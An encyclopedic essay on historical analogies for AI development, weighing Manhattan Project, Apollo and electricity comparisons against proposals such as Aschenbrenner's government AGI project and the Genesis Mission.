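# Historical analogies for AI development and when they apply

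## How an argument from a past project works

Historical analogies for AI development compare the building of advanced artificial intelligence to an earlier undertaking in science or technology. The best known is with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs. Writers on AI also use the Apollo Moon landings, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva), Intelsat (the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites) and the spread of electricity. They usually draw these comparisons to support a view about how AI should or will develop. Those who choose the Manhattan Project are usually recommending a secret state programme under one authority, or warning against one. Writers who compare AI to electricity tend to expect many firms, gradual adoption and piecemeal regulation.

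Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches capable humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at those tasks. A recurring proposal is to pursue one or the other through a crash programme, a state-funded effort that spends very large sums to reach a goal in a few years instead of decades. Similar proposals have come up outside AI. Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), compared the two projects with American energy research because some policymakers had decided that energy needed concentrated investment.

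### Source, target and what people carry across

Philosophers call the known past case the source and the case under discussion, here AI development, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of the argument. The source and target are alike in certain known respects, P. The source has another feature, Q. Therefore, the target also has Q, or something similar. The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, and someone making the argument may mean that Q is likely in the target or only that it deserves serious consideration.

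In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Metal points attract the fluid, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning, and he called for an experiment to check. Franklin's guess could be tested, but nobody can run the development of AGI several times under different management to see which works best, so an argument from a past project has to rely more on the analogy itself. Easwaran, reviewing the philosopher Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people use them mostly when they do not yet understand a subject well enough for anything better.

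People usually draw a forecast, a plan to copy or a warning from a past project. To make a forecast, they take an outcome of the project, such as finishing in three years, and expect the same of AI. The forecast holds only if whatever made the project quick also applies to AI.

A plan based on a past project copies one of its arrangements, such as an agency, a budget or a secrecy rule. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Current proposals include an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a government effort like the Manhattan Project and a research network modelled on CERN. The argument for such a plan holds only if the arrangement contributed to the old project's success and people want that kind of success again. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan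 Project* (2019), point out that the bomb project was a clear success only in the sense that it produced a device. Its scientists foresaw an arms race, and some of them urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but they had little influence on what happened next.

Some arguments from a past project use its failures as a warning. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 paper on how a government might run an AGI project safely, recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's incaution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. For instance, the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere at the first test. The paper concludes that a government AGI project should spend heavily on finding out how advanced Chinese AI really is. This warning applies as long as leaders could misjudge a rival and take risks as a result, whether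 or not AI resembles uranium.

Hatz uses cases like this one to defend nuclear comparisons in general. Critics often dismiss these comparisons because AI is software, spreads easily and comes mainly from private firms. Hatz replies that a cautionary lesson can survive such differences, and that sometimes a difference is itself the lesson, as when inspectors turn out to be unable to track software the way they track nuclear material. Hatz adds that nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. The defence is persuasive on those last two points, but differences between the cases can undermine a warning more than Hatz implies. One of the reviewed works holds that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, because the plan looked like a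 way to make American dominance permanent. This explanation offers a lesson for AI only if rivals today would see a similar offer the same way.

Sometimes an argument borrows only the past project's name. *Scaling Science* (2026) proposes an "Information Manhattan Project" in which researchers in many automated laboratories would build a shared scientific memory, which is nearly the opposite of how the original Manhattan Project handled information. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory has compared the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI-driven science, to Apollo in ambition and to the Manhattan Project in urgency, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026). The mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years, but neither comparison gives a reason to expect that it will. Such borrowing can still influence public opinion. The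 Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) cites a study in which an appeal to a historical analogy moved opinion towards a foreign policy action by about 7 percent.

### The test: causes in the source, obstacles in the target

Counting resemblances doesn't show whether a comparison is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example in which "has the same colour as", among swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, yet nobody would infer that congruent lines do. A resemblance can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold hinders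 life. Similarly, if secrecy slowed the Manhattan Project, a secret AI project would resemble it more closely than an open one would, but would also be slower.

To address this problem, the philosopher Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) distinguishes horizontal relations, the resemblances between source and target, from vertical relations, the links among features within each case. Hesse sets three conditions for a sound analogical argument. The source and target must share observable properties. The vertical relations must be causal, so that the shared features tend to occur with the feature being inferred. And the target must not be known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, but on Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

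The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the conditions too strict as stated, because mathematicians reason well by analogy without any observable resemblance, and because which properties are essential depends on what one is trying to infer. Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) addresses the second problem. The arguer first explains how the shared features led to the outcome in the source, which Bartha calls the prior association. This explanation identifies the features that matter. The arguer then checks whether the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it, which Bartha calls the potential for generalization. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The differences between boxes and rectangles matter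 to this analogy only if they affect a step in the proof about rectangles.

Hesse's causal condition and Bartha's two requirements together yield a test for any comparison between AI and a past project:

1. The features that AI shares with the project must have helped to cause the project's outcome.
2. No difference in AI's situation may cancel their effect.

The first part is harder to apply to history than to physics. Franklin had no causal theory of lightning, but he had a long list of matching properties, and the encyclopedia still counts his argument as plausible. A single project offers no such list. Hatz reports a complaint in the nuclear literature that lessons from the bomb rest on a sample of one, and that nobody can rerun the 1940s with one feature changed. Historians can, however, look at related cases. Germany's bomb project shows that talent alone was not enough to produce a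 bomb. It too had brilliant physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, but Martin and Halina note that it lacked the other ingredients of the American effort and was nowhere near a weapon when the war ended.

The philosopher John Norton holds that no general rule makes analogies valid and that the validity of each one depends on particular facts about the cases. The test's two conditions are compatible with that view, since an arguer uses them only to decide which facts to look for.

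### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught at Harvard, turned a similar caution into a procedure for government decision-makers in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they merely presume. When someone brings up a past case, the staff should list how it resembles the present and how it differs before anyone discusses what to do. The Field Grade Leader's guide to the book, written for military planners, retells one of its examples. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought at once of Manchuria in 1931, Ethiopia in 1935 and Austria in 1938. Those cases differed from Korea in region, world politics and domestic politics, and the differences become obvious once someone lists them.

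*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports that May suggested finding at least three similarities and three differences, and that a group with fewer should keep talking. Neustadt and May's *Thinking in Time* also recommends asking what new evidence would change a presumption. Its example of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers dropped weak parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade but kept the one between a surprise American air strike and Pearl Harbor. That parallel helped persuade Kennedy not to attack at once.

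A list of similarities and differences like this doesn't show how much each one matters. A single difference may defeat the analogy despite three similarities, because the similarities may have had no effect on the outcome. The list is useful because it records the factors to check, including those that the person proposing the analogy would rather leave out, so that someone can ask whether each one affected the outcome.

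### An example: three years to a bomb

The argument "the bomb took three years, so AGI could too" depends on when one starts counting. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* records that President Roosevelt approved production of the bomb on 19 January 1942, after a National Academy of Sciences report had found it feasible, and that the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945, a little under three years after the District was created. But the National Park Service begins its chronology with Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, six and a half years before Trinity. Martin and Halina count about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics before that. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to say whether AI today is where physics was in 1942, in 1938,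 or earlier.

Martin and Halina identify five conditions that made the speed possible. Physicists already understood fission, so the effort could go into the engineering problems of separating the rare uranium-235 from the common uranium-238, making enough plutonium, and getting the plutonium to detonate. The project had a narrow objective, one specific enough that everyone could tell when it was met, as everyone on the project could after Trinity. Refugee scientists from central Europe had joined a rising generation of American physicists, and the war let the government draw most of them into one effort. The government spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. Fear of a German bomb kept people working. The official historian F. G. Gosling, quoted in the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Historical Events*, describes the project's position by spring 1942 as "a clear goal, plenty of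 money, but too little time".

Each of these conditions is a premise of the forecast, so each must have a counterpart in AI unless there is reason to think it did not matter in the 1940s. Money is now the easiest condition to meet. Martin and Halina found no AI project near the Manhattan figure in 2019, but the largest technology companies now each spend more than that in a year on data centres and equipment. Rivalry between firms, and between the United States and China, provides some of the urgency. Experts are plentiful, though they work for competing employers. The other two premises are the most doubtful, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and about whether AI has reached the stage that the feasibility report marked for the bomb.

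Not every difference weakens the forecast. AI systems already write much of the code that companies use to build the next systems, whereas uranium did not help anyone design the bomb. If "could" means only that three years is not absurd, the argument may not need a strong match on every premise, but it does need a strong match on all of them if a government is going to base its budget on the date.

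### The past projects side by side

The projects people cite as models differ most in how narrow their objective was, who ran them and how much outsiders could see. Under central control, one authority sets the priorities, budget and division of labour for the whole effort. In open research, researchers publish their results, methods or products so that outsiders can check them and build on them. The opposite extreme is compartmentalization, a secrecy rule under which each worker learns only what their task requires. Electricity is included as a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving. Its history is largely one of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention.

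| Project | Dates | Objective | Who controlled it | Open or secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1947; first test in 1945 | A working atomic bomb | The US Army | Secret and compartmentalized |
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | A crewed Moon landing and safe return before 1970 | NASA, a civilian agency, with many contractors | Largely public |
| CERN | 1954 to the present | Fundamental physics at a shared laboratory, with no end point | A council of member states | Open, with a founding duty to make results available |
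| Intelsat | 1964–2001, then a private company | A single global system of commercial communications satellites | Member states and their telecommunications bodies, with a strong early American lead | Open to many states; commercial technology |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | The sequence of human DNA | US agencies with partners in several countries | Open, with rapid release of data |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence, with several military demonstrations | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, through universities and firms | Mostly unclassified |
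| Electrification | 1880s to the mid-20th century | None in common; light and power for many uses | Private and public utilities, later under regulation | Commercial, with patents |

Even the table's brief summaries give some reason to doubt arguments from any single project. Apollo and the Human Genome Project reached narrow objectives in public view, so secrecy cannot be a general condition of success. The Strategic Computing Initiative had a determined agency and a large budget but still fell well short of machine intelligence. The projects are also not independent of one another. The U.S. Department of Energy (2010) describes the Manhattan Project as the organisational model for American "big science" in the decades that followed, so the bomb and the Moon landing together provide rather less than two separate pieces of evidence.

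Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, does not match any one row. In late 2026 it is built by a few private companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with money from investors, customers and older lines of business. Their work is iterative research with no fixed end point. They release new models every few months, learn from how people use them, and build again. Other developers, the strongest of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These trail the best closed models by some months. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders see only part of what exists.

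## The case for a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI expect AGI to matter to national security as much as the atomic bomb did. They conclude that the government should run AGI development, roughly as the US Army ran the bomb project from 1942, rather than leave it to competing companies.

### How the Army built the bomb

In September 1942 the Army gave command of the project to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Within days Groves arranged to buy more than a thousand tons of Congolese uranium ore, approved the purchase of a large site in Tennessee and secured the right to claim the highest priority rating for scarce materials. A small committee under Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, supervised him, but Groves controlled the budget, picked contractors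 and settled disputes between sites. Copper was in short supply, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind the magnets of a uranium separation plant.

Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. Los Alamos is the best-known part of the project, but it accounted for only about 4 percent of the roughly $2 billion cost. More than 80 percent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Companies did most of the work at these two sites under contract. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main plants at Oak Ridge, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them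 did not know what they were making.

Physicists had already shown that a bomb was feasible, so Groves and Oppenheimer could judge almost every choice by whether it would bring a working weapon sooner. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb Los Alamos had planned for it. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which used explosives to compress the plutonium, and the project tested it the following July. A broader goal would have left more room to argue about whether to change course.

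Central control let the Army start building factories before scientists had finished the research, because one commander, Leslie Groves, could accept the risk of wasting the money. Secrecy hid the effort from Germany, though not from Soviet spies. It also hid the spending from nearly everyone in Congress, though a few leaders learned of it in 1944, so Groves never had to defend the budget in public. Because of the war, scientists agreed to move to the desert, DuPont agreed to work for almost nothing, and the government could tolerate waste that it would have had to explain in peacetime.

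### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AGI project in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He presents his main claim as a forecast that the US government will be in charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, whether people like it or not. The forecast has four steps.

1. Companies keep training models with far more computing power, and the models keep improving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents widely automate software engineering and other office work.
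2. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. Something similar happened with the bomb, when physicists who had dismissed Leo Szilard's early warnings changed their minds as experimental results came in.
3. A frightening event convinces Washington that AI will decide wars. A model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or investigators might find Chinese spies in American labs.
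4. The government draws the leading labs into one national effort, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner imagines an arrangement like the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not expect the military to employ the researchers directly. It might be a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the large cloud-computing companies, with the labs merging more or less voluntarily. The Manhattan Project was similar in that companies such as DuPont ran much of it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to hand over control of a product they already sell, while DuPont had no bomb business to give up.

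Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents for the timing of a government programme. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee on uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. American officials then ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was possible, and the full effort began only in December 1941. In early 2020, many American leaders dismissed Covid-19, and within weeks Congress was appropriating more than a tenth of GDP. Both cases show that a slow government can move suddenly once a threat seems close, but neither involved taking over an industry of competing firms. There was no bomb industry in 1941, and in 2020 Congress mostly spent money and left hospitals and drug companies with their owners. The precedents therefore support sudden and expensive state involvement in AI better than merging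 the labs into one.

Some commentators doubted Aschenbrenner's technical forecast, including Kannegieter (2024), who argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. So far the technical forecast has done better than the political one. AI systems now write much of the leading companies' code, but as of December 2026 the companies remain separate and the government has announced no AGI project of the kind Aschenbrenner described. The period his forecast covers runs until 2028.

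### Why advocates want one project

Aschenbrenner also thinks a government project is the only sane option, and he considers the risk of theft sufficient reason on its own. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He argues that no private company can withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal it. Protecting it would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside rooms built for classified material and physical protection for data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that similarly concluded that theft by well-resourced states may be impossible to prevent without government help.

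Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year researching *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the United States therefore has no lead until it secures them. They also warn that government ownership alone would not make a new data centre safe, because American data centres depend on Chinese-made components. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and the published version blacks out some passages, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

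If the Harrises are right about the spying, the labs need the state's protection, but they don't necessarily need to be merged. The government already protects secrets inside separate private defence companies, and the Harrises list measures it could take without a national project.

A stronger argument for public control concerns who would command superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects it to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and thinks it reckless to leave it to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed when first tested. In a footnote he adds that an executive trying to seize power would not need lab employees to cooperate, because AI would already have replaced most of them. But this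 also weakens his case for government control, because if AI systems do the work of officers and officials, fewer people could refuse a president's illegal order.

A single project could also slow down when it needed to. Competing companies may rush through dangerous stages because none of them wants to fall behind, while one project with a clear lead could, for example, delay a training run by three months to check a worrying safety result. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would have to make such decisions with confusing and incomplete information. He is not confident that it would make them well, but he claims that start-ups would do worse. The advantage would shrink if China were close behind, since the project would then face the same pressure as competing companies.

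### What the model prescribes

These arguments support a single project under a government chain of command, whose staff would need security clearances and work at sealed sites. Besides keeping secrets, its leaders would try to deny the technology to rivals. Aschenbrenner wants a close alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb. Other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, as countries under the later nuclear treaties received help with civilian power. The United States would enforce the bargain if necessary.

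Harris and Harris would pair the project from the start with counterintelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. They want safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. They also want a way for the technology's benefits to reach ordinary Americans.

These proposals drop some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks the government should not repeat the wartime practice of keeping Congress and the vice president uninformed, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also expects companies to sell civilian applications once the most dangerous period has passed.

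According to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a project would have to keep its lead, avoid war, keep its AI systems under control, turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other countries and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they consider the project unacceptably dangerous. Compared with today's lightly regulated competition, they think it would carry less risk of misuse by people such as terrorists, because fewer people could get hold of the models, but more risk of war and permanent authoritarian rule. They rate the two approaches equally bad on loss of control over AI. These are opponents' judgements, but they point to a difficulty in copying the Manhattan Project. Groves could succeed by delivering a device, while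 the head of an AGI project would have to deliver the system, control it and persuade rivals to accept American control of it.

### Official proposals and slogans

The idea reached Congress within months of Aschenbrenner's essay. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies.

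The priority rating directly corresponds to the one Groves obtained in 1942. The contracts are less like the Manhattan Project's, since the Commission would have paid several competing companies to go faster without asking them to merge or move to a sealed site. Critics objected that the Commission offered thin evidence that China was racing to AGI.

Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary, has used the comparison more loosely. On 28 February 2025 he said at Oak Ridge that "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2", according to WPLN's report of the same title, and that it was as critical for the United States to win this race as the first one. The work he described was largely on nuclear energy to power AI. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, he attended a news conference that day with Greg Brockman,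 a co-founder of OpenAI, and then an event where scientists from nine national laboratories tried out commercial AI models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright later again called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" on social media, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

Wright invoked the Manhattan Project for its urgency and its association with Oak Ridge. His announcements would not have put the labs under one commander or kept their work secret, and at the Oak Ridge event the government was trying out the companies' technology.

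### Guarding only the last steps

In July 2024, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises but disputed what follows from them. The premises are that investment in AI will keep rising, that it will produce AGI, and that AGI will become essential to military power. Tabarrok points out that electricity also spread quickly and became essential to every army, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. The same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments buy these things, but often they are not the largest customer.

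States can leave such industries alone because they keep military secrets in the last few steps of production. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but someone who understands both still cannot build one without the blueprints and engineers that the government guards. On this account, nuclear weapons are an outlier because governments oversee so much of the work that goes into them. Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI secrets would deserve the protection given to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine. Tabarrok replies that much of the supply chain for those machines is private and open.

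One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports Tabarrok's argument. To show that civilian uses follow military ones, Aschenbrenner notes that the B-29, Boeing's heavy bomber of the Second World War, cost more than the Manhattan Project, and that Boeing later used what it had learned from military aircraft to build the 707 airliner. But Boeing remained a private company throughout, so the state did not have to take over the industry to carry out the war's most expensive weapons programme.

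Tabarrok's reply works best if AGI resembles electricity, a raw input that becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with other tools and secret information. He supports this comparison with figures from Aschenbrenner's essay. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent, while Devin, an agent that adds software to a model, solved 14 to 23 percent. If military uses need similar additions, the armed forces can keep those secret and buy the underlying model from a company.

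But the additions may be the easy part. A few engineers can build a useful agent around a model in months, whereas training the model takes a huge data centre and closely held research. A rival that steals a model's weights has a working model, while one that steals a jet engine's design must still build the engine. A state that guarded only the additions would then be guarding the easier part. The additions also matter less as models become able to act on their own, and models have become much better at this since 2024. If a future model could plan an attack or design a weapon on request, the government would have reason to control the model itself.

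Even in that case, a government could guard the weights and the most valuable research methods without copying the whole Manhattan Project. Chip-making, data-centre construction and most commercial uses could stay private, and companies already sell access to their best models without handing over the weights. Aschenbrenner's defence-contractor arrangement is fairly close to this. The remaining disagreement is about whether the research teams should merge and answer to the state.

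### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a US government AI programme, by executive order. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), compares the mission to the Apollo programme instead.

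Under the order, the Energy Department connects federal supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, where researchers train scientific models and run AI agents. The order contains no plan to build AGI. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase in recent official documents does not mean the goal has changed.

In July 2026 the government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and federal agencies committed over $5 billion (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Further awards in October brought the first-year total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). The Genesis Mission has 369 participating institutions and 33 scientific challenges, according to the department's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering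 on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project applies AI to designing, licensing and building nuclear plants. Another aims to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A working atomic bomb | To double the productivity of American science |
| Time allowed | As fast as possible, in wartime | Ten years |
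| Control | One Army commander | The Energy Department, with the White House science adviser coordinating other agencies |
| Organisation of the work | Large sites built for the purpose | Hundreds of projects at existing institutions |
| Secrecy | Secret and compartmentalized | Public, with vetting of users and protection for sensitive data |
| Funding | About $2 billion, hidden from most of Congress | Over $5 billion from agencies, dependent on yearly votes in Congress |

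Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project in some ways. The Energy Department and several of its laboratories grew out of the wartime project, private companies are again doing much of the work, and the order describes AI as a race that the United States must win. It also sets strict rules on who may use the platform. But the programme lacks a narrow objective, a single commander and a secret to protect. No single event like the Trinity test could show that American science had become twice as productive. The order also tells officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries. Malmgren (2026) uses the label in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, but presents the programme as part of an effort to take control of science away from the bureaucracy. That makes the comparison odd, because the Manhattan Project put scientists under the Army.

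Genesis is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner's forecast is coming true, because it leaves the frontier labs independent and makes them partners and suppliers. Its budget is also small compared with that of the Manhattan Project, which it invokes. The agencies' $5 billion is about a sixth of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2019 dollars. Companies and other partners have promised a further $2.5 billion, largely as computing power and access to models.

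Congress has been reluctant to add more funding. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, Wilkinson reported on 23 November in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis Mission work across three of the department's offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding limited its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office diverted money from other research, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

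In late November the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December. On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released a bipartisan bill to extend temporary funding (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The bill contains full-year money only for Congress's own operations, military construction and veterans' affairs, so even if it passes, Genesis will still have no full-year budget for 2027.

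## The case for a public national programme like Apollo or Warp Speed

A government can fund and centrally run a project with a narrow objective without keeping it secret. The United States did this with Apollo in the 1960s and in 2020 with Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, cites both alongside the Manhattan Project as proof that the country can meet bold technological goals. But they worked in different ways, which affects what we can learn from each about AI.

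### How Apollo worked

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy publicly committed the country to landing an astronaut on the Moon and bringing him home before 1970. According to NASA's *Apollo* (1994), the Panama Canal was the only non-military technological project of similar size in American history. The goal had a deadline and a result that anyone could check, and NASA met it in July 1969.

NASA's leaders decided early that contractors would do most of the work. The number of contractor employees on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a chapter of the same history, and contracts took 80 to 90 percent of NASA's budget during the decade. Engineers at the newer spaceflight centres had to supervise the companies that did the building. Those in Houston in particular wanted to keep their hands-on work and independence, which caused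 friction with headquarters, according to *The NASA Family*.

Apollo had strong central control, even though NASA worked in public. A spacecraft from one company had to fit a rocket made by several others, so NASA borrowed a method from the military for joining the parts. *The Program Management Concept* gives the central role to Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had developed the Minuteman nuclear missile. Headquarters set common requirements, and managers checked how a change to one part would affect the rest. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, much of the headquarters staff's effort in 1963 went into a single book of specifications for the whole system. *A Meaning for Apollo* judges that the technology was largely within reach in 1961 and that managing it was harder.

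NASA also had to face its failures in public. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA published its review board's findings in April, Congress held hearings, and no American crew flew again until October 1968. But Congress learned only after the fire that Phillips had written a harsh review of the spacecraft's main contractor in 1965.

Apollo could be open partly because its purpose was to impress the world, which a secret landing could not have done. A rival that read about the Saturn V rocket still had to build one, whereas a rival that has copied an AI model's weights already has the model. Apollo's success as an open programme therefore does not show that publishing AI research is safe.

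### Chessen and Martell's proposal

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that Apollo is a better model for a national AGI programme than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They were responding to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, and they agree with it that the United States should lead in AGI. They estimate that each project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or $100 billion a year today.

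Their main concern is that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and they think a secret military programme would make people suspicious. Their evidence is nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. This example is weaker than it looks, because nuclear power lost support even though the American government had promoted it as a peaceful technology since President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. The industry also suffered from the Three Mile Island accident and rising construction costs.

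Chessen and Martell also expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner control over everyone else. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work, they argue that the country that applies it most widely will gain the most. They want the government to pay for varied research because private money is concentrated on transformers, the design behind today's language models. If China found a better design, the United States could be caught unprepared.

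Finally, they warn that a Manhattan-style race would favour China, which builds power stations and data centres quickly. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and it adds five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. They think presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project would reduce the risk of conflict.

Their programme would fund:

- **Adoption:** AI education, shared tools for particular industries, and advice for small businesses on the model of the agricultural extension offices that help farmers.
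- **Civilian uses:** personalised teaching, health care, government services and cyber defence.
- **Research:** technical approaches that companies neglect.
- **Safety and security:** accident prevention, tests for national security threats, and protection of models from theft.
- **Data:** records of machines acting in the physical world and of experts solving real problems.
- **Energy:** new power generation, especially from nuclear fission.

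The programme would also conduct diplomacy with China. But it's hard to see why China would find the programme much less threatening than a military project. Apollo was part of a race with the Soviet Union, and Chessen and Martell recommend their programme as a way to achieve American "AI dominance". They also praise Apollo for producing technology with both civilian and military uses, which would worry a rival.

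The Trump administration has not followed their advice on tone. Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes AI as "a race to achieve global dominance". In September 2026 President Trump proposed an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, a branch of the US military. He gave few details of its mission or authority, according to Graham's *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* (2026).

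### Whether Apollo's success supports it

Kennedy's goal gave NASA a reason to postpone work that did not help land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home by 1970. Chessen and Martell's programme has no deadline or single goal. They want civilian uses with measurable benefits, so its parts could have their own targets, such as a certain amount of new generating capacity. But officials would still have to decide how to divide money between schools and reactors.

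In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mission. Innovation missions, such as Apollo, create a first-of-a-kind technology. Infrastructure missions apply existing technology across a country. The Interstate Highway System, for example, ran from 1956 to 1992 and cost about $700 billion in 2023 dollars, compared with $177 billion for Apollo. They think a programme to spread a nearly finished technology would look more like the highways. They also doubt that a mission can solve a problem with many social causes, and give the War on Drugs as an example.

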